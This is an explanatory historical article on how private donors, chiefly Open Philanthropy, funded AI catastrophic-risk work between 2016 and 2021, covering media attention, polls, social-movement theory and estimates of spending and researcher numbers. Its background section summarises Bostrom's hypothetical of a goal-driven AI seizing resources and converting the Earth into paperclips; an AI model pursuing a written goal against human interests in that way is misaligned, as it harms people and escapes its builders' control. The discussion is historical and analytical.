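# Philanthropic funding of AI risk work, 2016–2021

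## Background: the first wave of concern, the donors and the idea of an attention cycle

Between 2016 and 2021, a few private donors paid for most of the work outside companies on the danger that advanced AI could cause a global disaster. The largest was Open Philanthropy, an American grantmaker renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. The subject drew a burst of publicity in 2014 and 2015 and a much bigger one in 2023. During the attention trough between them, the public and the press mostly looked elsewhere, but the donors kept funding the work.

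AI catastrophic risk (AI risk for short) is the possibility that advanced AI causes a global disaster through accident or misuse, or because people lose control of it. AI safety is the research and policy work that aims to reduce this risk. The donors did not mean the smaller matters that engineers also call "safety", such as whether a driverless car brakes in time.

### Why people worried so early

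In 2015 the best AI systems could label photographs and play old video games, but none could hold a sensible conversation for long. Worry about AI catastrophe therefore rested on argument rather than incidents. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the fullest version of the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

Bostrom argued, roughly, that a machine able to do most intellectual work as well as a person might go far beyond human ability quite quickly. More matter, energy and computing power would help it achieve almost any goal its builders had given it, so a powerful enough machine would have a reason to acquire them, including those people need to live. In his best-known example, a factory system whose final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible converts first the Earth and then large parts of the observable universe into paperclips.

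Open Philanthropy's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an early report that helped the grantmaker decide which subjects to look into further, called specific scenarios like the paperclip story unlikely but the general kind of failure plausible. It also corrected a common misreading by explaining that the machine in Bostrom's story may understand perfectly well what people want, but pursues the slightly different goal its builders wrote down.

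The staff also had some cruder reasons. Humans dominate other species through intellect, mostly without malice, and a more capable machine might dominate humans in the same way. Humans evolved from their hominid ancestors in a short time, so the gap in intelligence may be small in absolute terms, but its consequences were enormous. Engineers can vouch for a bridge because they know the limited range of conditions it will face, whereas a general-purpose AI agent would work in conditions nobody had listed in advance, perhaps too fast for anyone to correct it by trial and error. Machine learning had also made much more progress on acquiring knowledge than on acquiring suitable goals.

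All this is a chain of analogies, and Open Philanthropy described the central argument as "highly speculative". Its staff did not know when such machines might arrive. They pointed out that loss of control requires an AI that has very broad abilities and chooses actions to reach a goal, and that narrower systems might change the world, and the risks, well before such an AI exists. They gave nearly equal weight to misuse, such as governments using AI for surveillance or to run military operations so well that rivals would fear for their nuclear deterrent. Dario Amodei, then a researcher at the Chinese company Baidu and an adviser to the grantmaker, suggested that this last danger might be among the most serious and least studied.

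Critics thought the subject was premature or worse. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whose essay "The Myth of AI" opened an online debate in 2014, compared belief in AI to a religion and thought this belief hid the people who were not paid for the data that made the systems work. The grantmaker's staff considered the debate typical of the objections and were not persuaded.

Donors had two reasons to spend money then rather than wait for better evidence. In surveys, many AI researchers gave a substantial probability to machines being able to do most human jobs within 10 to 40 years. Open Philanthropy also took up the subject because the stakes looked high and few other philanthropists seemed to be paying attention. By that reasoning, a lack of public interest is a reason to give, so a fall in publicity need not deter such a donor.

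### How the warning reached the public

Brigitte Nerlich's *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (2023) traced the idea of existential risk from AI through British newspapers from 2007 onwards. When the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies. The tone became more serious in May 2014, when *The Independent* ran an article by the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Prompted by the Hollywood film *Transcendence*, they wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction would be a mistake, "potentially our worst mistake in history".

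Celebrities also drew much of the attention to AI risk. Elon Musk tweeted in 2014 that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", and newspapers repeated Hawking's warning that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". Nerlich found that Musk's name appeared more often in the British press from 2015, alongside those of Bostrom and Martin Rees, the Astronomer Royal.

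The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small nonprofit whose president is Tegmark, held a conference on the subject in January 2015 and published an open letter that leading machine learning researchers signed. The letter was mild, calling for research to make AI robust and beneficial, and the accompanying research agenda listed loss of control as one concern among many. Musk then gave FLI $10 million to pass on to researchers.

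Open Philanthropy admitted that it did not know how many of the letter's signers thought loss of control was a real problem. Its staff reasoned that if the signers did think so, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, they had signed without engaging with the question, which was also concerning because the people best placed to examine the risk might be failing to do so. This is a suspect way to estimate the size of the danger, since it gives the same answer whatever the signers believed. It works better as a way to choose where to give, because a donor can pay someone to study a question that the expert community has not looked into.

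In the summer of 2015 Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter against autonomous weapons, which newspaper readers could easily have taken for part of the same campaign as the earlier letter about research. That December Musk, the investor Peter Thiel and others announced OpenAI, at first a nonprofit laboratory with a promised $1 billion. No government set up a body to prevent AI catastrophe until 2023.

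### The donors and the organisations

Two research groups had worked on the problem since well before the publicity. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught theorist, co-founded the Singularity Institute in 2000. The institute, which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), studied how to build a very capable machine that does what its makers intend, mostly through mathematics. Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study threats to humanity as a whole. Around 2015, each group had a budget of about $1 million a year. A third group, the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), began in 2016 at the University of California, Berkeley, under Russell, who had co-written a leading AI textbook and could establish the subject in an ordinary computer science department.

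Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer and co-founder of Skype, was the most prominent early donor. He gave heavily to MIRI and helped found the Cambridge centre and FLI. Open Philanthropy had far more money, most of it from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, a former journalist. Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between Good Ventures and GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky had co-founded.

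Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways to do good, connected these people. Its members judge both donations and careers by how large a problem is, how neglected it is, and whether extra effort can make a difference. Anyone who accepted the argument for AI risk at all would rate it very high on size and neglect. A donor and a new graduate could therefore reach the same cause by the same reasoning, often after reading the same blogs and going to the same conferences, and the graduate could then apply for a job that the donor's money had created.

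The ties among these people predate most of the money. GiveWell's readers took an early interest in MIRI, and its staff spoke to Tallinn and MIRI in 2011. Karnofsky published an assessment of MIRI in 2012. In 2013 he met MIRI to discuss its strategy, along with Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, a doctoral student at Stanford. Amodei and Steinhardt were advisers to the future grantmaker, and Amodei later helped found the AI company Anthropic. A group this small can move quickly and knows whom to trust, but it includes few outsiders who might object.

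### Downs's cycle and what happened when people tested it

In *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs proposed a five-stage issue-attention cycle to explain why public interest in most grave problems fades, using the American environmental movement as his example.

1. In the pre-problem stage a bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed.
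2. Then comes alarmed discovery, often after dramatic events such as the American city riots of 1965 to 1967. People are frightened and at the same time confident that society can fix the problem soon.
3. People begin to realise what a solution would cost. Part of the cost is money. The larger part is that the problem often comes from arrangements that benefit millions of them, as smog comes from cars.
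4. Interest declines. Some people get discouraged, some suppress a thought that threatens them, others are simply bored, and by now a newer issue is competing for their attention.
5. In the post-problem stage the issue sits in a long limbo, with occasional returns of interest.

The last stage matters most here, because Downs did not think an issue falls back to where it began. Governments set up new agencies and programmes during the burst of interest, and these almost always outlast it. Downs's example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, created as part of the War on Poverty, which still ran programmes after poverty was no longer a central public concern.

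Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, checked this against the record of the US federal government. They coded 2,071 events between March 1933 and July 1982 in which the government created, replaced or abolished an organisation, and sorted them by policy area and decade. Almost every area had at least one clear peak decade. For five areas, among them defence, welfare and transportation, they reported that activity after the peak averaged 66 per cent more than before it. Housing, which peaked in the 1940s, did not show this pattern in their counts, with 16 events in the 1930s and 13, 20 and 16 in the decades after the peak. They also compared the record with 79 Gallup polls on the country's most important problem. In seven of twelve areas, organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern, and in four it peaked in the following decade.

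So attention does rise and fall, at least in federal organisation charts, and it does leave a residue. Other evidence fits the cycle less well. *Media coverage of sustainable development issues* (Barkemeyer and Holt, 2011) examined 112 newspapers around the world and found that coverage of sustainability rose clearly over about two decades, with no return to obscurity. Political scientists in Canada argued through the late 1990s over whether attention to nuclear energy and acid rain there had followed a cycle. Downs himself expected the pattern only for problems that directly hurt a minority, come from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and lack lasting excitement.

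AI risk fits Downs's attention cycle awkwardly. In 2015 it had hurt nobody, and no dramatic event had set off the alarm, except perhaps a film. Few members of the public weighed the cost of a solution. One could equally say that AI risk never left the pre-problem stage, in which experts are alarmed and the public is indifferent, and that 2014 and 2015 saw only a brief rise in attention within that stage. On either reading, AI risk lacked the public institutions that Downs relied on to sustain work on a problem when attention was low, so any lasting work had to depend on private money.

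### How a movement survives when nobody is listening

Sociologists call this kind of survival abeyance. Taylor and Crossley's *Abeyance* (2022) defines it as a holding pattern in which a movement sustains itself in a hostile environment and so provides continuity from one stage of mobilisation to the next. Verta Taylor had developed the idea in a 1989 study of the American women's movement between the 1940s and the 1960s, particularly the National Woman's Party, which had campaigned for women's suffrage.

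The party had 60,000 members in the last years of that campaign. By 1945 it had about 4,000, and by 1952 only 1,400, of whom perhaps 200 were active. The press treated feminists as neurotics. The remaining members kept working, and when the political climate changed they helped to bring about the presidential commission on the status of women in 1961 and the inclusion of sex in the ban on job discrimination in the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Four of the ten people who signed the founding statement of the National Organization for Women, the main organisation of the new wave, belonged to the party.

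According to the summary in Kaftan's *The Turkish Women's Movement in Abeyance* (2020), Taylor credited such groups with maintaining a movement's activist networks, preserving a stock of goals and tactics, and giving members a shared identity and sense of purpose. Taylor then named five features that let a group do this. Temporality is how long the group can keep its members. Purposive commitment is their willingness to do the work whatever sacrifices it requires. Exclusiveness means restricting membership, which keeps out less committed people. Centralisation means control from a single centre, which gives stability when there are too few people to run branches. Culture covers the friendships, rituals and beliefs that make life on the margins bearable.

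Two of these features held the party's core together but also kept it small. Its leaders preferred a small elite, which one member described as an "'elect body' with a single point of agreement", and refused to let state branches recruit more widely. Members rebelled at least twice over the autocratic style of their leader, Alice Paul. In a letter that circulated in 1947, critics accused Paul and the people around her of looking down on everyone else as common folk.

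Later scholars raised other objections. Kaftan reported Paul Bagguley's complaint that Taylor focused too narrowly on formal organisations, although many movements are loose networks that may disappear entirely in a bad decade. Holland and Cable, who studied a local campaign group in Knoxville, Tennessee, found that its ups and downs owed more to its internal organisation than to the political climate. Traci Sawyers and David Meyer thought that a movement can lose policy victories through abeyance itself, because groups that withdraw from politics miss opportunities. According to *Understanding the Evolution of Social Movements*, an Australian National University project on the women's movement, feminist offices inside the Australian government could not survive without visible activism outside it. This is evidence against Downs's confident view that institutions persist by themselves.

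The comparison with AI safety is loose. AI safety had no mass membership to lose, and it met indifference more than hostility. Most importantly, its people drew salaries, whereas the women of the National Woman's Party had worked largely out of devotion. Salaries can sustain work that would otherwise depend on commitment, but funding can stop more readily than devotion. Funding also centralises influence in its own way, because a donor who supplies much of a field's income has influence over it without holding any office, and no dissident branch can vote the donor out.

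There are therefore two questions to answer about 2016 to 2021. The first is whether the donors' money kept together a core of people, ideas and organisations that would otherwise have scattered, or mostly paid people who would have carried on anyway. The second is what the core lost by being small and depending on so few funders, both in research that nobody at the centre wanted and in allies that nobody sought.

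## How little attention AI catastrophe received between 2016 and 2021

Newspapers wrote little about AI catastrophe from 2016 to 2021 and a great deal about it in 2023. But there is hardly any evidence that attention fell after the burst of 2014 and 2015, as calling the period a trough suggests. Attention may well have been higher in 2018 than in 2015.

Attention to AI catastrophe is hard to measure, partly because researchers rarely count articles about it separately. Most count every article that mentions AI, or AI together with any kind of risk, so stories about biased software, job losses and car crashes go into the same total as stories about human extinction.

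### The counts that come closest to catastrophe alone

In June 2023 Nerlich searched the newspaper database Nexis for "existential risk" together with "AI" or "artificial intelligence" and found over 2,000 English-language articles since 2005. About 200 were from British newspapers. These start in 2007, so they average about one a month, and the average for the quiet years must be lower because the total includes the spring of 2023. Nerlich described an uptick in the English-language total from around 2017, although the graph's caption puts it after 2018. Either way, interest was rising during the years when it was supposedly low.

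"Existential risk" is a term from Bostrom's circle, and the best-known warnings by Hawking and Musk did not use it. Nerlich's count therefore leaves out articles that quoted only those warnings, and probably misses part of the first burst of coverage. Some of the later growth may come from journalists picking up the phrase. Together, these effects could hide a real fall in coverage after 2015.

Two scholars writing in The Conversation, one who studies ancient ideas of the apocalypse and one who studies press coverage, used different search terms. They collected every article from 1980 to 2023 in the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post* that contained "apocalypse" or "apocalyptic", removed those about religion and entertainment, and kept the 9,380 that mentioned nuclear war, disease, climate change or AI. AI was "practically absent" through 2015. In 2023, for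 the first time, more of these articles mentioned AI than nuclear war.

They do not give yearly figures for 2016 to 2021, and a sober report of Hawking's warning might not use the word "apocalypse". Still, their result makes it harder to believe that attention peaked in 2015. The World Economic Forum's *Two mistakes about the threat from artificial intelligence* (December 2014) described the media as "buzzing" with worries about an existential threat. It probably seemed that way to people who followed technology, but there was too little such coverage to show up in what three large newspapers wrote about the end of the world.

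The third count relies on people reading the articles. For *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers* (2019), Chuan, Tsai and Cho searched five widely read American dailies from January 2009 to September 2018 for "artificial intelligence" and found 2,485 articles. Their coders classified a sample of 399. "Threat" was the main topic of 34 of these, about 9 per cent, compared with 143 for business and the economy.

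The researchers sampled articles in proportion to the number published each year, so the sample also shows how fast coverage of AI grew. By their percentages, it has about 10 articles from 2014, 24 from 2015, 67 from 2016, 123 from 2017 and 142 from the first eight and a half months of 2018. The share of articles that touched on threats was highest in 2018, and the total was much larger than in 2015, so readers of these papers came across more talk of threats. However, "threat" is a looser category than extinction, and the coders found that the papers discussed threats to human existence in little detail, while articles on job losses or privacy were more specific.

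The only finding of a decline concerns AI in general. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024) cites work by Nguyen and Hekman, who found that reporting on AI in quality English-language newspapers had dropped since 2018 and suggested that 2018 was the peak of a hype cycle. This would be a dip within the trough, from a level well above that of 2015, and does not match the decline that Downs's cycle predicts after a first alarm.

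### What the growing coverage was about

Most of the growth went to AI as a business and to harms that were already happening. Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, searched the 387,051 articles that the *Wall Street Journal* published between 2016 and 2025 for any that contained at least one of 33 AI terms, such as "machine learning" or "chatbot", and at least one of 139 words for risk or uncertainty, such as "danger" or "crisis". The search found 7,787 articles. Their share of the *Journal*'s articles rose from 0.31 per cent in 2016 to 7.70 per cent in 2025, most sharply after 2022. If the *Journal* published about the same number of articles every year, that is roughly 120 articles in 2016, or one every three days, and about 3,000 in 2025.

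The filter would let in irrelevant articles, such as one about a banking crisis that mentions a chatbot. Shen checked for these by sorting the articles into 18 topics by vocabulary and reading the 20 most typical articles in each. Shen then dropped the four topics in which at most three of the 20 discussed any harm from AI.

Shen then compared the remaining 14 topics with a list of seven kinds of AI risk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and social and economic harm each matched at least one topic. The category for AI safety, failures and limitations, which includes severe system-level failures, matched none. The test is coarse because it compares lists of words, and the sample includes a headline about a "godfather of AI" who still feared human extinction. But even with 2023 included, catastrophe did not become a regular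 theme of the newspaper's AI coverage.

British coverage had a similar slant. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen studied eight months of reporting in six outlets in 2018. According to the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, a company's product, initiative or announcement prompted nearly 60 per cent of the articles, and a third of the sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities. Left-leaning outlets stressed ethics and discrimination, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics.

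Chuan and colleagues found that ethics came up in 8.1 per cent of the articles in their American sample in 2017 and 26.8 per cent in 2018, a much bigger jump than any they reported for threats. The 2021 report of AI100, a long-running Stanford study of the field, credited the press with raising awareness of bias, opaque systems and inequality, but criticised it for exaggerating AI's potential for both good and harm.

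Politicians also talked more about AI. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) found that mentions of AI and machine learning in the proceedings of the US Congress and the UK Parliament were still rising in 2020, though they fell in Canada. These counts do not separate mentions of catastrophe from other mentions of AI. The closest assessment came later, when a senator told a hearing of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee in the 2023–2024 Congress that members had paid considerable attention to many of AI's public safety risks but less to catastrophic ones, such as terrorists using AI to develop unconventional weapons.

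Few companies were worried about AI risk of any kind by the end of the period. *The AI Risk Observatory* (2026), a study of corporate annual reports, found that 28 reports from 2020 mentioned an AI risk, or 2.8 per cent of the total. By 2025 the share was 41.2 per cent.

### Events that interrupted the quiet

AI catastrophe occasionally made the news. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one. That June the *Guardian* ran a long interview with Bostrom, who compared humanity to small children playing with a bomb. Later that year the AI researcher Oren Etzioni complained about the coverage of long-term risks and surveyed researchers to show that most did not share Bostrom's fears. MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* was a direct reply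 to Etzioni.

Musk was behind much of the news in 2017. In July the *Independent* quoted him calling AI "a fundamental existential risk for civilisation", and in August he and 115 other specialists from 26 countries called for a ban on autonomous weapons. In October DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, which had learned Go from the rules alone. Anjana Ahuja wrote in the *Financial Times*, "Boy, can the demon play Go", a reference to Musk's earlier description of progress in AI as summoning the demon.

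Some people in the field thought this was far too much attention. On 2 September 2017 the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote of being "surrounded by hysteria" about AI and welcomed an article by Etzioni, published in the *New York Times* the day before, that argued against the idea of an existential threat (Brooks 2017). Brooks also had fears about jobs in mind, but a leading roboticist would hardly have written this if the subject had been getting no attention that year.

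Galanos (2019), in *Exploring expanding expertise*, found that the warnings continued through 2018 and traced their influence on policy documents in the European Union, Britain and the United States. Galanos complained that the warnings came from distinguished scientists and entrepreneurs whose expertise lay elsewhere, and that AI specialists were largely missing from the debate.

In February 2018, 26 experts, including people from OpenAI, FHI and the Cambridge centre, published *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*. The *Independent* described its picture of the next ten years as terrifying. The report covered how criminals, terrorists and governments might misuse AI fairly soon, and had little to do with machines escaping control. The fuss over GPT-2, a program that could write passable paragraphs, was also about misuse. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but held back the full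 version until November, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam.

Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, published *The Precipice* in March 2020. Ord rated "unaligned" AI, meaning AI whose goals differ from those of people, as a more likely cause of existential catastrophe than climate change. The *Guardian* introduced Ord as "one of a tiny number of academics" who assess such risks. The book probably had less chance of starting a debate about AI because the pandemic was taking over the news. The three American newspapers in the apocalypse study linked disease to the apocalypse almost three times as often from 2020 to 2023 as in all of the 2010s.

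Nerlich's year-by-year account of the British press has no entry for 2019 or 2021. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, Americans usually searched Google for OpenAI less often than for Blockbuster Video, a rental chain that had closed in 2014, according to AI Impacts' *How popular is ChatGPT?*.

### The scale of the change in 2023

Ryazanov and colleagues collected 5,846 articles that mentioned AI from 18 of the most visited free news sites in English, covering the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. They report a tenfold rise in coverage in their abstract, but the monthly averages in their results, 132 articles before the release and 842 after, show a rise of a little more than sixfold. They gathered the articles through Google, which may favour recent ones, so the true increase could be smaller.

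The tone also changed. Two people independently read sentences about danger, 200 from each half of the year. One judged that AI was the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones, and the other's figures were 31 and 67.5 per cent. Much of the increase came from sentences about practical matters such as fraud. The share about broad or unspecified threats from AI, which would include most talk of catastrophe, roughly doubled to between 28 and 31 per cent.

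So catastrophe still received the smaller share of attention in 2023. *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024) shows the same pattern in the Swedish press, where articles about short-term risks increased steeply from January 2023 and articles about long-term risks increased more gently. But the absolute amount of attention to catastrophe had grown. In the spring of 2023 more than a thousand people signed an open letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems, Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading laboratories signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In December the US Senate held a forum on "Guarding Against Doomsday Scenarios", where Omaar (2023), an analyst at a technology think tank, gave evidence.

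That June, Nerlich began writing about "alignment", the usual name for research on giving AI the right goals, and admitted having previously known the word only in connection with car tyres.

### What people said when pollsters asked

Unlike media coverage, opinion polls measure what people say when someone else raises the subject. The polling company YouGov asked British adults the same questions in 2016, 2022 and 2023, so its polls are the best evidence of how public worry about AI catastrophe changed over the years of low attention.

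| British adults who | 2016 | February 2022 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| put robots or AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction | 5% | 7% | 17% |
| want the government to make contingency plans for threats from robots or AI | 27% | 44% | 64% |

The figures come from YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase...* (2023). For comparison, 38 per cent chose nuclear war and 31 per cent chose climate change in 2016, according to Curtis's *Brits agree with Donald Trump* (2016).

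Hardly anyone moved AI into their top three causes of extinction during the trough, but support for government planning for threats from robots rose by 17 points between the 2016 and 2022 polls, the biggest change for any threat. People can want such plans without expecting extinction, so the increase may reflect growing coverage of everyday harms.

The wording of a poll question can affect the results more than several years of news. In March 2016, 36 per cent of respondents to a YouGov poll for the British Science Association agreed that AI threatened the long-term survival of humanity, according to Business Insider's *Over a third of people think AI poses a threat to humanity* (2016). A few months later, only 5 per cent chose AI when YouGov let respondents name up to three likely causes of human extinction. In a Monmouth University poll, probably taken in 2015, 44 per cent of Americans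 were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could one day threaten the human race's existence.

*U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, by Zhang and Dafoe, describes the fullest survey of the period. The Center for the Governance of AI, then part of FHI, had YouGov question 2,000 American adults between 6 and 14 June 2018. The researchers were hardly neutral, since Bostrom ran FHI, but they registered their analysis in advance and weighted the answers to represent the adult population.

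The Center for the Governance of AI asked survey respondents to suppose that machines could one day do almost all economically relevant tasks better than the median human. *High-level machine intelligence* reports that 34 per cent expected the result to be harmful for humanity, including 12 per cent who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. Another 26 per cent expected it to be good, and 18 per cent did not know. The median respondent gave a 54 per cent chance that such machines would exist by 2028. AI researchers surveyed in 2016, who were given a stricter definition of such machines, had put the chance at 50 per cent by 2061.

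In a year when American newspapers seldom discussed the risk, about one American in eight accepted that AI might end in extinction, and many thought advanced AI was close. But respondents considered other problems more pressing. Of the 13 challenges in governing AI that the survey listed, they rated surveillance, fake online content, cyberattacks and data privacy highest for importance and for likelihood within ten years. The researchers also showed some respondents a message about AI's threat to humanity before asking whether the United States should invest more in military AI or cooperate with China to avoid an arms race. According to the Center for the Governance of AI, the message did not change their answers.

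## How much money and how many people: the estimates and how they were made

Spending on AI safety grew several times over between 2016 and 2021, but the exact growth is uncertain. No official body tracked so small a field, so the totals come from a handful of people, mostly in or near effective altruism, who added up grants and staff lists. Much of the gap between their figures comes from disagreements about who belonged to the field and which year to count a grant in.

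### Farquhar's count of spending, 2014–2017

Sebastian Farquhar made the earliest of these estimates in the Center for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017). He estimated spending at $1.75 million in 2014, $3.28 million in 2015 and $6.56 million in 2016, and forecast $10.5 million for 2017. In 2014 almost all the work took place at FHI and MIRI. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had some explicit programme on AI safety, most of them small.

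Farquhar included a project only if the people working on it described it as AI safety or if others in the field pointed to it. If an organisation also did other work, Farquhar estimated what share of its projects counted. The totals exclude computer scientists who worked on auditing, transparency or software verification for other reasons, as well as policy work on the AI of the time. They therefore cover only the community of people who thought they were working on the problem, which is smaller than the range of research that might help solve it.

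Farquhar also tried to count money in the year it was spent. This mattered most for the grants that followed Musk's gift to FLI. According to the Future of Life Institute's *$11M AI safety research program launched*, it chose 37 research teams in 2015 to share about $7 million from Musk and Open Philanthropy. Money takes months to pass through a university's bureaucracy, so Farquhar assumed that the teams spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016 (roughly $2.6 million), 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. If Farquhar had counted all $7 million in 2015, the totals would have been about $10 million for 2015 and $4 million for 2016. The field would have seemed to shrink by more than half in the year when dozens of new projects started work.

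Companies did not publish safety budgets, so Farquhar estimated how much time their researchers spent on safety, based on conversations with some of them and with people outside the companies. He assumed each researcher cost $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. At the end of 2016 DeepMind had the equivalent of three or four full-time safety researchers, most of whom had only just arrived. OpenAI and Google Brain, Google's other AI laboratory, had perhaps 0.5 to 1.5. At that rate, the total comes to between $1 million and $2 million a year.

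Several of the companies' researchers had come from MIRI and FHI, so the field's spending could rise without anyone new joining it. Farquhar estimated that a lightly funded researcher who moved from a nonprofit to OpenAI would cost about ten times as much, and warned that the growth in company spending might overstate the growth in work. The increase would have been much smaller for MIRI's staff, because MIRI's budget of $1.75 million for seven research fellows already came to $250,000 per fellow, including support staff and other activities.

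Farquhar called the 2017 figure "a very loose guess". The forecast left out a centre that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio was planning and a second round of FLI grants, and Farquhar had not asked the new research centres how fast they could hire. Later writers nevertheless treat the figure as a record of what happened, and many give it as about $9 million. They seem to have taken that number from a copy of the article, AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017), although its text also gives $10.5 million. The difference may come from the Center for Applied Rationality, a nonprofit that runs workshops on reasoning. Farquhar assumed that it would spend $1 million in 2017 but added this only to the pie charts, so the other chart may show a total nearer $9.5 million.

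The description of Farquhar's estimate has also changed. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a career guide from an advice organisation in the effective altruism movement, says donors gave around $9 million in 2017. Farquhar's total included what companies spent on their own researchers, so it is not directly comparable with later totals of grants. The *Timeline of AI safety* lists a single Open Philanthropy grant of $30 million to OpenAI that year, almost three times the forecast for the whole field. The figures do not contradict each other, because OpenAI received the money over three years and did much besides safety research.

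### One grant, counted two ways

Suppose a donor awards a research group $6 million in July 2017 to cover three years of costs. A count by award date puts all $6 million in 2017. If the group spends the money evenly, a count by spending date puts $1 million in 2017, $2 million in each of the next two years and $1 million in 2020. With the delay that Farquhar assumed for university grants, the figures would be nothing in 2017, $2.2 million in 2018, $1.9 million in 2019 and $1.9 million after that.

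If the donor renews the grant in 2020, the award count shows two peaks with two empty years between them, even though the group employed the same people throughout. Someone looking only at 2018 might conclude the donor had lost interest.

Award dates indicate when donors decided to support something. Spending dates are a better guide to how much work was going on, which matters more for judging whether the field kept going through the period of low attention. Most counts for the years after 2017 still start from awards, because donors publish award dates in their databases, while usually only the recipient knows when it spent the money.

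### Counts of grants, 2017–2021

80,000 Hours' *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) estimates that effective altruists gave about $40 million for AI risk in 2019, a tenth of the $416 million they gave to all causes. The estimate was first made in early 2020. Most of it comes from Open Philanthropy's grants database, with the grants for 2017, 2018 and 2019 averaged because many covered three years or more.

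For other donors who cared about the long-term future or building up effective altruism, 80,000 Hours added $30 million a year. The author tallied the medium-sized donors known personally, rounded up a bit, and divided the money among causes by impression. The result leaves out company spending, Open Philanthropy's running costs and anyone who did not give as part of effective altruism. So the $40 million is mostly a three-year average centred on 2018, plus a guess. It is still good enough to show growth, because it is about six times Farquhar's $6.56 million for 2016, even though Farquhar's figure included companies.

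Some of that growth comes from a looser definition. Farquhar counted only the part of each organisation's work that concerned AI safety, whereas a count from a donor's database includes the full amount of any grant the donor filed under AI risk, including the $30 million for OpenAI.

In *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, Grilo (2022) looked for a trend in 107 grants in Open Philanthropy's AI risk category. The analysis was a paid work trial for Epoch, a group that studies trends in AI. Grilo converted every grant to 2020 dollars, added up the grants awarded in each year from 2015 to 2021, and fit a straight line through the seven totals. The line rises by $9.3 million a year.

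Grilo does not list the yearly totals in the text, but uses the fitted line to forecast $105 million in 2025, including inflation of 1.75 per cent a year. That is about $96 million in 2020 dollars. The line rises by $9.3 million a year, so it gives about $59 million for 2021, $40 million for 2019 and $22 million for 2017. A fitted line of this kind passes through the average of its data, so its value for the middle year, about $31 million in 2018, is also the average for all seven years. Open Philanthropy's awards for AI risk from 2015 to 2021 therefore came to about $216 million in 2020 dollars. This total is much more reliable than the value for any single year, because it does not depend on whether giving followed a straight line.

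The evidence for an upward trend is weak. The calendar year explains 42 per cent of the variation in the annual totals, and the standard error of the slope is $4.9 million, so the data are compatible with anything from almost no growth to growth of about $19 million a year. Grilo reported 90 per cent confidence that annual giving had risen, but this is a common misreading of the p-value, which was 0.114. That value means that if there were no trend, seven years of data would still produce a slope at least this far from zero about 11 per cent of the time.

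Grilo found no meaningful trend in the size of grants. After a reader objected that the method suited the data badly, Grilo tested the distribution of grant sizes and found that it was far from a bell curve, though the logarithms of the amounts could well follow one. In such a distribution, a few very large grants make up much of the money, so yearly totals vary widely depending on whether a year includes one.

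Grant databases can also mislead careless users. Open Philanthropy's website could show several labels for a grant, but the downloadable file kept only one. A reader of *Historical EA funding data* (2022), a spreadsheet of grants by effective altruist donors, commented that they had found only $1.8 million for AI in Open Philanthropy's grants for early 2022. The compiler replied that a grant of more than $13 million from that March had the AI label on the website but appeared in the file only under "Longtermism", a broader label for work on the long-term future. For the same reason, Grilo found only three grants with the AI label in the file, and used the website's labels to arrive at 107.

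Open Philanthropy also published its grants months after making them, so a count made too soon shows a false decline. The spreadsheet's compiler corrected for this by assuming that about half of each year's grants were made between January and June. Private donors who did not publish their grants are not counted.

### Counting people

Money is an imperfect measure of effort, and several people tried to count researchers instead, usually in full-time equivalents, where two people working half-time count as one. *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (McAleese, 2022) lists some earlier attempts. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that there were about 30 technical researchers, who work on AI systems or the theory behind them, in 2017. A Vox article gave about 50 for 2020, and a presentation gave fewer than 100 for 2021. These figures are the recollections of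 well-placed people, and Todd later said that the thread with the figure of 30 had been off the top of his head.

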